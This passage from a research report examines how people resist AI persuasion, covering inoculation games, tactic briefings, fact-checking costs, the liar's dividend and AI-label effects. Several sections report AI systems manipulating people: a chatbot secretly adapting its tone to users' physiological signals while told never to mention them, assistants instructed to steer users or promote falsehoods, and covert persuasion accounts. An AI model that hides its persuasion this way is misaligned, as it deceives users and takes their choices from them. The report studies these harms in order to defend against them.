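| She discovers every one | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| She discovers one in five and ignores the rest | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| She discovers one in five and counts the rest as right | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

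The last row is flat only because the starting trust happens to equal the share of errors that stay hidden. With other starting points, trust would drift towards that share. A user who began at 0.50 would increasingly trust an AI that was always wrong.

Trust changes more slowly, in either direction, when a user has more experience with an assistant. A user who starts at Beta(80, 20) has the same trust of 0.80, but it is based on a hundred remembered answers, so it takes 61 observed failures to bring it below 0.50. If she discovers one failure in five, the assistant will have given about 305 wrong answers by then. An assistant that has been reliable for years could therefore mislead its users for quite a while before their trust fell to match its accuracy.

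Real people don't count failures as neatly as the model does. In the model, trust is 0.57 after four observed failures. In the experiments with feedback, 61% of people still followed the always-wrong adviser when they were unsure of their own answer, and 21% did when they were sure of it. How much people rely on advice depends on how sure they are of their own answer as well as how much they trust the adviser.

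The model also treats every failure alike, although a deliberate lie should reduce trust in an adviser much more than an honest mistake. An AI that misstates one fact by accident may answer the next question correctly, but one instructed to mislead may be slanting everything it writes. A user who recognised deliberate deception would have good reason to stop listening after a single failure. Participants in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues could not tell deception from honest error. After seeing the adviser fail all four times because of its instructions, they rated honest error at 5.7 and deliberate deception at 5.9 on a seven-point scale.

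## Whether resistance can be taught

People learn from experience only after something has misled them, and often they don't learn even then. A lesson beforehand might prevent the mistake. Psychologists have worked on such lessons since the early 1960s, and researchers have recently begun to test them against AI persuaders. The lessons often make people harder to persuade, at least for a while, but it is much less clear that they help people tell sound messages from misleading ones.

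### From refuting arguments to teaching tactics

Inoculation teaches people to resist a manipulative argument or tactic by warning them about it and showing them a weak, refuted example. The psychologist William McGuire, who proposed the theory, compared it to a vaccine, which uses a weakened virus to prepare the body for the real one. The warning motivates people to defend their view by making them feel it is under threat, and the weak example gives them practice defending it.

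Suppose a woman supports a cap on rents in her city. A leaflet warns her that campaigners will try to change her mind, quotes a weak argument that rent caps have never helped anybody, and rebuts it by naming tenants who kept their homes because of one. When she meets a stronger argument against the cap, she is already in the habit of rebutting. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, a 2026 paper on AI literacy, cites a meta-analysis in which this resistance extended to arguments that the lesson had not covered. This is useful if the cap is a good idea, but it makes her harder to correct if the cap is a bad one, because McGuire's method protects whatever a person already believes.

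The modern form, often called prebunking, teaches people to recognize manipulation tactics instead. Nobody can refute every false claim in advance, but many false claims use the same tactics. *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation* (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2019) describes the best-known example, a browser game called Bad News. The player becomes a producer of fake news and builds a following with six techniques, such as impersonating people, stirring up emotions and spreading conspiracy theories. More than a million people have played it, according to *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025). Short videos can reach even more people. One field experiment showed 90-second lessons to about 5.4 million YouTube users in the ad slot before a video.

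In the first large trial of the game Bad News, about 14,000 players rated the reliability of headlines before and after playing, and they rated the false ones as less reliable afterwards. In later experiments with about a hundred people each, this effect became negligible within nine weeks unless the researchers kept testing the participants during that time. The extra tests may have worked like the reminders in workplace phishing training, though the effect of those reminders also fades.

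### More discerning or more suspicious

A lower rating for false headlines could mean that players had become more discerning or just more suspicious. To distinguish these explanations, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19. They measured discernment by how often a person rates a randomly chosen true item as more reliable than a randomly chosen false one. This measure is similar to d′, but it doesn't assume that the ratings of true and false items form bell curves of equal width.

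The table shows how much people changed between the first test and the last, in standard deviations.

| | Inoculation game | Tetris or nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discernment | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Suspicion of all news | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

People who played the games became clearly more suspicious than the control groups, but not detectably better at telling true posts from false ones. In one group of 1,771 Go Viral! players, the chance of rating a true post above a false one rose only from 89% to 90%.

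Players in the trial of 14,000 did score 0.17 standard deviations higher on discernment, but their suspicion also rose by 0.40. The researchers had invented the false headlines, while the true ones had been widely reported. Players were nearly certain of the true headlines before they started, so greater suspicion would have mainly lowered their ratings of the false ones, which would have looked like better discernment.

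Other laboratories then tested Bad News with more true posts. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023), four teams found that the game reduced belief in false posts, as before, but reduced belief in true posts by about as much. The paper adds that players may have started to use the rating scale more harshly without believing the posts any less.

The inoculation researchers replied with a bigger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos improved discernment, and neither made people more suspicious overall. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford says the analysis moved him back towards thinking inoculation works, but he points out that all the data came from the research group's own studies. If those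 studies shared a flaw, such as false headlines that were unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them wouldn't remove it.

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint that pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, supports the critics. It reports that inoculation and media-literacy training made people readier to call information false but no better at telling true information from false. Paying people for accuracy did improve their discernment, without making them more suspicious. Part of what people lack may therefore be motivation.

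A single study's result can depend heavily on its choice of headlines. In one study of 1,002 people in India, discernment improved by 0.45 standard deviations after they played Bad News, but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and her co-authors gave 150 Indian participants the same headlines, swapped the order of the two sets for about half of them, and found no gain. The chance of rating a true headline above a false one was 73% before the game and 72% after. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and each test had only two true headlines.

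The gains that survive such checks are mostly small. In exploratory analyses of a climate experiment, *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that one lesson made people 0.11 standard deviations better at rejecting false arguments against climate action. The lesson didn't help them judge true statements, or false ones in favour of action. In an experiment with 2,558 people, the game Bad News produced no gain on its own, but adding exercises with feedback produced a gain of 0.06. Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke found no benefit from either the game or practice with feedback among 282 Americans.

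Inoculation can probably improve discernment slightly, but by so little that the choice of test headlines decides whether a study detects it. Seabrooke and her co-authors suggest that the gain is small because Bad News teaches people to spot false news but gives them little practice at recognising true news, and because the techniques it teaches also appear outside false news, as when reputable newspapers publish polarised coverage.

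### Playing the part of a language model

These lessons teach people what misleading messages look like. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried teaching people about the sender instead. In LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes, the participant plays a language model in training. She first predicts the next word in a text, then imitates sample answers, then picks whichever of two acceptable answers would earn the higher reward. Wrong choices raise her error score. She also sees examples of manipulation and writes persuasive messages about losing weight.

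The experiment had 274 American participants, of whom 141 took the tutorial and 133 watched a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked with a GPT-4o agent in one of three scenarios. One agent asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to extract money by any means and for no particular cause, and one helped to book a hotel while favouring certain "Featured" options. Participants knew that no real money was involved.

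The tutorial reduced the odds that the agent succeeded by 42%, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 66%. In the control group, 32.4% of people paid the agent that had no cause. If the average effect applied to that agent, the tutorial would have cut this share to about 22%.

With the tutorial, persuasion succeeded less often in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to build a general resistance. They also see some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity than those who hadn't ($72 against $63) and less to the agent without a cause ($43 against $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the money was imaginary, so the amounts may not reflect what people would really give.

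The other sign is weaker. People who had taken the tutorial rated the hotel agent as more truthful, which Fan and colleagues interpret as a better appreciation of ethical persuasion. Yet by their own count, the agent most often used biased information, followed by claims of scarcity. The higher rating could equally mean that the tutorial made some people less alert to subtle steering.

It isn't clear why the tutorial worked. It raised people's scores on a questionnaire about AI literacy, but those scores didn't predict who resisted, and neither did trust in AI. The tutorial may simply have reminded people about manipulation a few minutes before they met it. A trial could compare the tutorial with a short warning, and test people again a month later, to see whether the other 14 minutes add any benefit.

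### Warnings and briefings

Short warnings have done about as well. Orchinik and Rand used a four-sentence warning that, by their main estimate, roughly halved the change in people's views. A second estimate, measured in points on the rating scale, is that the warning reduced the change by 2.06, about a quarter of the average change of 8.42 without a warning. The two estimates weight the topics differently, and the 8.42 is very uncertain (0.50 to 16.34).

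People who have been warned don't necessarily stop listening. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who had read the chatbot's instructions wrote slightly more messages than the control group, 3.4 compared with 3.0. But the researchers required at least two rounds of conversation, and outside an experiment some people would presumably leave at once.

A disclosure can also change what people think of a persuader more than it changes their views. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a chatbot that secretly adapted to participants' physiological signals. After the researchers revealed this halfway through the session, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their attitudes shifted much as before. Tiredness or practice could explain the lower ratings, because they always came in the second half of the session.

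The most careful attempt to teach tactics against AI-written falsehoods comes from Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They used a language model to identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, and sorted these strategies into 13 groups. In an experiment with 749 American adults, some participants read about the groups, practised spotting them, and read a reminder that a persuasive strategy doesn't make a claim false. Everyone then rated 20 claims for believability on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o had written the false ones.

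On average, the briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. The gap widened by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) for claims about unfamiliar topics and by 0.04 for claims about familiar ones. Inoculation usually lowers belief in true claims too, but here that belief stayed the same. Briefed participants named one of the taught strategies in only 4.1% of their explanations for false claims, compared with 1.3% among participants without a briefing, so most people evidently judged the claims in some other way.

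### What it costs to check the facts

Tactic training depends on misleading messages containing tactics that honest ones lack. About 65% of the false claims in Guo and colleagues' collection appealed to authority, but honest messages do this too, as when a doctor cites a clinical trial. The training is even less suited to an AI that persuades by supplying facts. If most of its claims are relevant and true but a few are false, knowing the names of six techniques won't help a reader find the false ones, so she has to check the claims.

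In the debate experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an average AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. Suppose that four of them are false, and that the reader needs two minutes to check each claim. If she picks claims at random, the chance that she finds at least one false claim depends on how many she checks:

| Claims checked | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed (minutes) | 6 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 74 |
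| Chance of finding a false claim | 30% | 46% | 73% | 96% | 100% |

Checking every claim would take more than five times as long as the typical 14-minute conversation. Spot checks are a better use of her time. With ten checks, she would probably learn that the source is unreliable, although she still wouldn't know which of the other 27 claims to believe. Even checking every claim wouldn't reveal a relevant fact that the AI had left out.

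The sender's effort is tiny by comparison. In *Just the Facts*, the AI wrote an average of 1,226 words per conversation about a conspiracy theory. At the speed Hackenburg and colleagues recorded, writing that much takes about four seconds. Shorter replies wouldn't help the reader much. The concise version of the AI still made 17.7 claims per conversation, only about a third fewer, and checking them at two minutes each would take 35 minutes.

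The effort of checking an AI affects how much people rely on it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations made people rely less on a faulty AI only when checking the explanation took less effort than doing the task themselves.

### Letting another AI check

A reader could match the sender's speed by using a machine to detect manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built one that monitors a conversation with a chatbot and warns the user when it detects tactics such as flattery or a bias towards one brand. It runs separately, so it doesn't rely on the chatbot to report its own manipulation.

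In one experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a manipulative chatbot. Without help, participants followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards. Warnings during the conversation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to each warning, the figure was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either. Teaching people about the tactics beforehand didn't significantly reduce compliance, although groups of about 30 are too small to rule out a modest effect.

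The warnings reduced compliance with steered recommendations without making people better at spotting manipulation. In every group, most participants flagged no manipulative messages, and flattery was both the hardest tactic to notice and the most effective. This resembles the phishing trial by Lain and colleagues, where a warning on the email helped far more than a training page. But the experiment didn't measure compliance with good advice, so the warnings may have reduced that too.

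Guo and colleagues' results suggest that it may be easier to teach an AI assistant than its user. They gave GPT-4o-mini the same briefing on tactics, and the gap between its ratings of true and false claims grew from 0.77 to 2.06 points, a far larger gain than people showed. But when the briefing left out the reminder that a persuasive strategy doesn't make a claim false, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, became worse at telling the claims apart because it rated true ones lower, as the Bad News players had.

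Help from an AI may not teach people to spot misinformation on their own. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real and discussed them with GPT-4o, which could search the web. Their accuracy rose by 21% with the assistant's help. On new items without help, it was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. The study had no comparison group without the assistant, so boredom could have contributed to the decline.

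The benefit is also a best case, because the researchers tried the assistant on 55 news items before the study and removed the six it got wrong. Real users can't remove the items it gets wrong. The assistant also persuades people in much the same way as the chatbots they might want protection from. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who got no feedback were about as ready to follow an adviser who was always wrong as one who was always right. Someone who relies on one AI to check another has to choose a trustworthy checker, with little evidence unless an independent party has tested it.

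## When suspicion spreads to honest messages

A reader who can't judge a message herself, and doesn't know which AI to trust to check it, can protect herself by believing less of everything. Inoculation games seem to have taught some players to do this. But much of the harm falls on people who wrote to her honestly, such as the bank whose fraud alert she deletes or the friend whose apology she thinks a chatbot wrote. How suspicious she should be depends on how common misleading messages are, and on how harmful it is to believe one or to reject an honest message.

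### When rejecting a message pays off

Let π be the share of messages that are misleading. The reader can make two mistakes. She can reject a sound message and miss a clinic appointment, or she can accept a misleading one and lose her savings. She should reject a message when accepting it has the higher expected cost:

P(misleading) × cost of being fooled > P(sound) × cost of a wrong rejection

Both probabilities are her estimates after reading the message. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is misleading equal the odds before she read it, π ÷ (1 − π), multiplied by the strength of the evidence. The evidence is how many times more often a misleading message would look like this than a sound one would. Substituting and rearranging gives a threshold:

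evidence > [(1 − π) ÷ π] × (cost of a wrong rejection ÷ cost of being fooled)

If one message in twenty is misleading and both mistakes cost the same, the evidence has to exceed 19. If half are misleading, it only has to exceed 1. (With equal costs, this is the cut-off used earlier for phishing emails, before taking the logarithm and dividing by d′.)

The table shows what happens to 1,000 messages when a reader rejects 60% of misleading ones and 40% of honest ones, as in the example at the start of this report.

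| Share of messages that are misleading | 5% | 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading messages rejected | 30 | 300 |
| Honest messages rejected | 380 | 200 |
| Honest messages rejected per misleading one caught | 12.7 | 0.7 |

She behaves the same way in both columns. When misleading messages are rare, she rejects about 13 honest messages for each misleading one she catches, so she would do better to believe everything unless being fooled is at least 13 times as bad as rejecting an honest message. When half of her messages are misleading, her habits work better than believing everything, even if the two mistakes are equally bad.

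Growing machine persuasion can therefore make it rational to be more suspicious. Suppose being fooled is ten times as bad as rejecting an honest message, and two readers each adjust their threshold accordingly. One has a d′ of 0.51, as in the example above, and the other has a d′ of 2.

| Share of messages that are misleading | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed to reject | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
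| d′ = 0.51: misleading messages rejected | 16% | 68% | 98% |
| d′ = 0.51: honest messages rejected | 6% | 48% | 94% |
| d′ = 2: misleading messages rejected | 75% | 85% | 93% |
| d′ = 2: honest messages rejected | 9% | 17% | 29% |

The less discerning reader goes from believing almost everything to believing almost nothing. The share of honest messages she accepts falls from 94% to 6%, even though honest senders have done nothing differently. Real people surely adjust less sharply, but the example shows why poor discernment harms honest senders so much once misleading messages become common.

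The reader also counts only her own losses. If she ignores a genuine charity appeal, she loses very little but the charity loses a donation, so her best threshold for ignoring messages is lower than the one that would be best for everybody. However, falling for a false message can also harm others, since she may pass it on.

### The dispute over human gullibility

Psychologists disagree about whether people are already too trusting or too wary. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber and colleagues argued that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. If listeners believed everything they were told, speakers would exploit them until they no longer benefited from listening, and communication would break down. Listeners therefore consider whether a speaker is competent and honest, and whether a claim fits what they already believe. Mercier, a co-author, extended the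 argument in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that propaganda and political campaigns mostly fail to change minds, and that people err more often by trusting too little than too much.

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) took nearly the opposite view in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, proposing that people accept a statement as they understand it and that rejecting it takes a further step. Their participants read crime reports in which red text marked false statements. Those who had to do a second task while reading gave longer prison sentences when the false statements made the crime sound worse. *Cognitive biases and emotional triggers make AI-generated images highly deceptive* (Setionago, 2026) describes research on emotional AI images that exploit cognitive biases to attract huge engagement on Facebook, although people can click on an image without believing it.

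If people are vigilant, AI should persuade them mainly when it gives reasons they can't find fault with, and should lose influence as they find it unreliable. The larger danger then is that they also stop listening to honest messages. If people are gullible, false claims should work about as well as true ones, especially on busy people, and they should become suspicious only when something prompts them to.

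Each view has some support. Mercier's view fits the news experiments pooled by Pfänder and Altay, in which people erred towards doubting true stories. It also fits Goel's study, described in Tech Policy Press, in which 29% of participants moved from an inaccurate belief to a more accurate one after a short conversation with ChatGPT. The debate experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues fit the gullibility view better, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A defender of Mercier's view could reply that participants had reason to trust a debate partner the researchers had supplied.

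Both sides may be right about different messages. People can be vigilant only if they have something to check a claim against. They can check a headline that contradicts what they know about a politician, but not a plausible figure that a chatbot quotes about an unfamiliar housing policy. If so, people will be too trusting of particular claims in a conversation and too wary of whole categories of message that they have heard are suspect.

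### Politicians who call true reports fake

When people distrust a whole category of messages, it is easier to discredit a true report. As people learn how realistic deepfakes (AI-made video, images or audio of real people) have become, a liar can more believably claim that a genuine recording is fake. This is called the liar's dividend, an idea the Brennan Center credits to the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron.

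Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested this in *The Liar's Dividend* with five experiments on 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched one of four real scandals in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or called the story misinformation in a statement the researchers had written. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

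When participants had read about the scandal, the two claims raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with silence. In the first experiment, the share who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even members of the other party became less opposed. When participants had watched a video of the scandal, the claims made no significant difference in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, from November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Convincing fake video has become much easier to make since then, so video evidence may now do less to protect the truth.

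The claims may not have worked by making people doubt the story. In the last experiment, the share who believed the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 36%, but earlier experiments with vaguer questions found no significant change. Some participants may have admired the politician for fighting back.

Claiming misinformation also did not raise support significantly more than a plain denial, so some of the dividend may come from lying in general, which politicians could do long before deepfakes. It did raise support by 0.10 standard deviations more than an apology did, which gives a guilty politician a reason to lie. Fact-checking eliminated the gain in a further experiment.

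The suspicion was mostly limited to the story in question. When a politician called the story fake, participants' general trust in the media was no lower than when the politician stayed silent. That trust was already low, at 23% to 33% in the groups whose politician stayed silent. Schiff and colleagues also tested only one such claim per scandal, so a voter who hears the accusation every week might respond differently.

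### True headlines with an AI label

Labels can also cast doubt on true reports, without anyone lying. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people. In the first, Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT had written half of the 16, and journalists or the original hoaxers had written the rest. An "AI-generated" label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for a "False" label.

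The AI label reduced trust in true and false headlines by about the same amount, whoever had written them, so it made people more skeptical but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Journalists' headlines also lost trust when the researchers labeled them as AI-generated, an error that an automatic detector might make. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the human ones.

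In the second experiment, the "AI-generated" label lowered ratings only when participants read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, or when they had no explanation of the label. It had no significant effect when they learned that AI had polished a journalist's article or written a first draft from a journalist's sources. Readers evidently assume the most extensive use of AI unless someone tells them otherwise, so a newspaper that uses AI to tidy its prose and doesn't explain the label gets the same lower ratings as if AI had done everything.

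Labels did not change belief in the unlabelled headlines or reduce trust in news in either experiment, whereas in the image study described earlier, labels affected unlabelled posts. The penalty for labelled news may not be consistent either. Lee's (2026) article on AI-written apologies, *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*, cites a review in which the ten studies that isolated the effect of disclosure did not consistently find lower trust.

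### Doubts about thanks and apologies

People seem to be more suspicious of kind messages than of hostile ones. *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* (Dunn, 2026), published in December, describes University of Michigan research in which people were more likely to question the authenticity of positive AI-written messages than negative ones. This may be because people often have a motive to fake warmth but seldom to fake hostility.

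Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, offer another explanation, which is that a message is evidence about its sender's character and AI help weakens that evidence. An apology normally makes the sender seem warm, so the sender seems less warm when people learn that AI helped. By the same reasoning, AI help should make someone who sends a message of blame seem less cold.

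The evidence is stronger for kind messages. In one experiment in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, an AI label significantly lowered the sender's perceived warmth when he thanked someone or apologised. When he bragged or blamed someone, the label slightly raised his perceived warmth, as predicted, but the increase was not significant. Each comparison had only about 70 participants.

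If this asymmetry extends to public debate, an AI-written attack could keep most of its persuasive power while a sincere attempt at reconciliation lost some. This is a guess, because these studies measured how people judged messages and their senders, not how much the messages changed people's minds.

Suspicion can also reach messages that show no sign of AI. Lee describes two experiments by Cao and Li, published in October 2026, in which 546 and 561 participants, mostly Chinese students, played a teacher receiving a student's apology or thank-you letter. Messages seemed less sincere when they showed signs of AI help, and clearer signs had a larger effect. Some participants first watched a 90-second video about AI in everyday conversation. This made them more suspicious of the next message, even though it showed no such signs, and they therefore rated it as less sincere. In the thank-you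 experiment, this suspicion also made them less willing to return the kindness.

In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, however, Zhu and Molnar (2025) found almost no suspicion of this kind among 647 Americans who were shown messages. Participants thought much worse of the sender if they learned that AI had written the message. If they learned nothing about its origin, they thought as well of the sender as participants who were told that a human had written it. Lee reports that even a note that the sender might have used AI did little harm, and that 46% of the participants had used AI to write a message in the previous two weeks. Molnar writes in an article for the University of Michigan that participants' own use of AI made little or no difference to their judgements, which surprised the researchers.

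The results may differ because a video devoted to the subject is a stronger reminder than a short note. But the participants also came from different countries, and playing a teacher may encourage people to look for cheating. If the strength of the reminder is the reason, most people currently give unlabelled personal messages the benefit of the doubt, and a wave of news stories or public warnings could end that. *AI-Mediated Communication*, the Airbnb study described earlier, offers some support for this idea, since AI labels lowered trust only in mixed sets of profiles.

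People can also wrongly suspect someone of using AI. In a study covered in Popular Science's *Sounding like an AI chatbot may hurt your credibility*, pairs of people discussed policy, some with AI-suggested replies. Using the suggestions led partners to rate each other more positively. But people often judged a partner more harshly if they suspected him of using AI.

### What people say and what they do

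Surveys show widespread unease about online content, but no sudden collapse of trust. In Gallup's September 2025 poll, 28% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media, a record low, down from 31% a year earlier. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, which covers 48 countries and territories, found that 40% of people trusted most news most of the time, the same as in the previous two years, and that 58% worried about telling true news from false online. American trust in the media had been falling for decades before chatbots appeared, so the Gallup figures can't show how much AI has contributed.

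Such surveys are a poor guide to how people treat a particular message. After the first headline experiment, 62% of participants told Altay and Gilardi that AI labels would make them believe a headline less. The labels did have that effect, but it was under three percentage points. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which an AI label on nutrition advice made no meaningful difference, possibly because many people overlooked it. Only about 42% of those shown the label recalled any mention of a source.

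People also say they want honesty from senders but don't reward it. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found that people view both AI-written and AI-assisted messages less favourably. Lee reports that participants in that study said disclosing AI use was important, yet gave lower ratings to messages that did so. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), one reader trusted the writer of a persuasive text less even though AI had contributed only 10% of it.

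Setionago (2026) reports in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* that people also tend to think others rely on AI far more than they do themselves. They therefore overestimate how many of the messages they receive are AI-written. If they also treat AI use as a sign of insincerity, they will reject more honest messages than the actual share of AI-written messages justifies.

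These reactions give senders a reason to hide their use of AI. Lee describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people in which workers who disclosed their AI use lost some trust, while those exposed by someone else lost the most. A sender who expects nobody to find out therefore does best by saying nothing. Even people who write everything themselves may feel pressure to prove it. Hale (2026), in *Study finds people are starting to fear sounding like AI*, reports that professional content creators now worry about this. Lee expects people to show sincerity in ways that are harder to delegate, such as mentioning a memory only the sender and recipient share, making a phone call or meeting in person. These take more of an honest sender's time, and a charity with 50,000 donors can't visit each one.

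## What this implies for the risk of manipulation

An honest charity may need hours to show a donor that it is sincere, while a fraudster can have a language model write a new appeal in seconds. How well people can protect themselves therefore depends on how quickly they learn to resist a tactic and how quickly senders replace it.

### A race between learning and novelty

Suppose a new tactic fools a person with probability s₀ the first time she meets it. Each encounter in which she recognises the tactic cuts that probability by a share r. If she recognises it every time, the probability on encounter number k is s₀(1 − r)^(k − 1). After m encounters the sender switches to a new tactic, which starts again at s₀. The m probabilities form a geometric series, and adding them up and dividing by m gives:

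average success = s₀[1 − (1 − r)^m] ÷ (mr)

In the table, s₀ is 10% and r is 0.1. In the second row she recognises only one attempt in five, which on average has the same effect as dividing r by five.

| Encounters before the sender changes tactic (m) | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She recognises every attempt | 8.2% | 6.5% | 4.4% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| She recognises one in five | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.3% | 6.4% | 4.3% |

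If a person recognises every attempt, a sender who keeps one tactic for 50 encounters fools them about once. Changing tactic every five encounters raises that to about four times, although the person learns equally quickly in both cases. Senders can also use each new tactic on a whole audience, so even one that takes some work to invent takes little work per person.

These figures are illustrative, and r could be very different in practice. The ten-question quiz by Liu and colleagues gives a rough idea of its size. People given wrong advice by Claude made more errors than people working alone, but the gap shrank from about 23 points on the first question to 9 on the tenth, or by about a tenth per question. That may overstate how fast people usually learn, because many participants already knew some of the answers.

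The model leaves out several things that help audiences. People warn each other, so a tactic can fail on someone who has never met it. What people learn from one tactic may also make them more skeptical of the next, which would then start below 10%. Good tactics may also be scarce. For example, a language model can reword a boss's fake request for gift cards many times without finding a second plausible reason for the boss to want them.

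The model also leaves out two things that help senders. People forget, so an old tactic can work again after a few years, and a sender who mainly supplies relevant facts may never need to change tactics. Finally, the model counts only misleading messages, so a reader who deleted everything she received would do very well in it, even though she would miss the accurate messages too.

### Adaptation the target cannot see

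A chatbot can change its approach with every reply, whereas someone who writes to thousands of people has to choose a tactic in advance. *Sensed but Not Told*, a November 2026 study, tested an extreme version of this by giving a chatbot access to physiological signals. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they had chosen. In half of the conversations, the model received the measurements after each turn, along with instructions to infer the person's state, pick a suitable tone and never mention the signals.

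Before the disclosure, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all the conversations, before and after the disclosure, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals (53%) and 12 of 46 without them (26%). The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the signals. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% without them.

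A user would struggle to learn to resist this. She can't see which signal prompted a change of tone, and the next reply may use a different signal. In the race model, the sender changes tactics almost every time, so the target recognises almost none of them.

The result still needs a larger replication. In the main experiment, the model received either both the signals and the instructions or neither, so the instruction to choose a tone may have caused part of the effect. In a preliminary test, judges saw emotional adaptation in nearly every response when the model had both, and in 15% when it had only the instruction. But that test did not measure whether the responses persuaded anyone. The study also cites large experiments in which tailoring messages to personal characteristics added little to a strong generic argument. Better adaptation may therefore matter less than it seems, at least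 where a well-informed generic argument is already very persuasive.

### Four situations compared

Audiences face very different odds depending on how machine persuasion reaches them.

| | Exposure | Visibility of the persuader | Feedback | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolicited mass messages | Many sent, few read | Usually an obvious stranger | Some, mostly from other people's losses | Fast |
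| Personalised fraud | Rare for any one person | Hidden behind a trusted name | Clear, but often after the loss | A new message for each target |
| Covert accounts in online discussion | Unknown, because readers can't count them | Hidden | Almost none | Fast, since new personas are cheap |
| A trusted assistant that steers its user | Frequent, and started by the user | The assistant is visible but its goal isn't | Rare and late | One new instruction can change every conversation |

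Audiences are best protected from mass messages, mostly because filters remove many of them and people ignore the rest. A mass message also has to reach many people, which gives filters and alert readers many chances to catch it. The evidence for this protection is strong for ordinary spam, since researchers have measured how rarely it leads to a purchase. It is weaker for political messages written by AI, because election polls are too imprecise to detect small effects.

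With personalised fraud, each person has few chances to learn. In the model, someone who meets five such attempts in her life falls for 8.2% of them, even if fraudsters never change tactics. Simulated attacks on thousands of employees give fairly good evidence that personalised emails get more clicks than generic ones. It is much less clear how much money people lose as a result, because the simulations stop at the click or the password. Procedures probably help more than experience. A company that requires a phone call before any change of bank details is protected even when its accountant believes the email.

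The evidence is weakest for covert accounts. The main field case is the undisclosed Reddit experiment, which took place on a forum whose members had asked for counterarguments. The influence operations that OpenAI caught mostly failed, but an operation skilled enough to persuade many people may also be skilled enough to stay hidden. Readers can't learn much from covert accounts they never detect, so the defence depends on the company that runs the platform. It can check whether accounts post at the same times or share an IP address, which no individual reader can do.

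When an assistant steers its user, the user is exposed to it often and can't see its goal. Experiments provide strong evidence that hidden steering works within one conversation, whether the assistant is promoting a book or a wrong answer to a physics question. The evidence over longer periods is thin and less alarming. The eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues found almost no effect when the subject seldom came up. These experiments show only what an assistant could do if someone instructed it to mislead, not how often companies give such instructions.

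### An assistant told to promote conspiracy theories

Four experiments by Costello and colleagues come closest to testing a misleading assistant. In them, an AI argued for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Fact-checking classified about nine in ten of these theories as false, so if arguing for the truth gave the AI a consistent advantage, it should have lowered belief more easily than it raised it.

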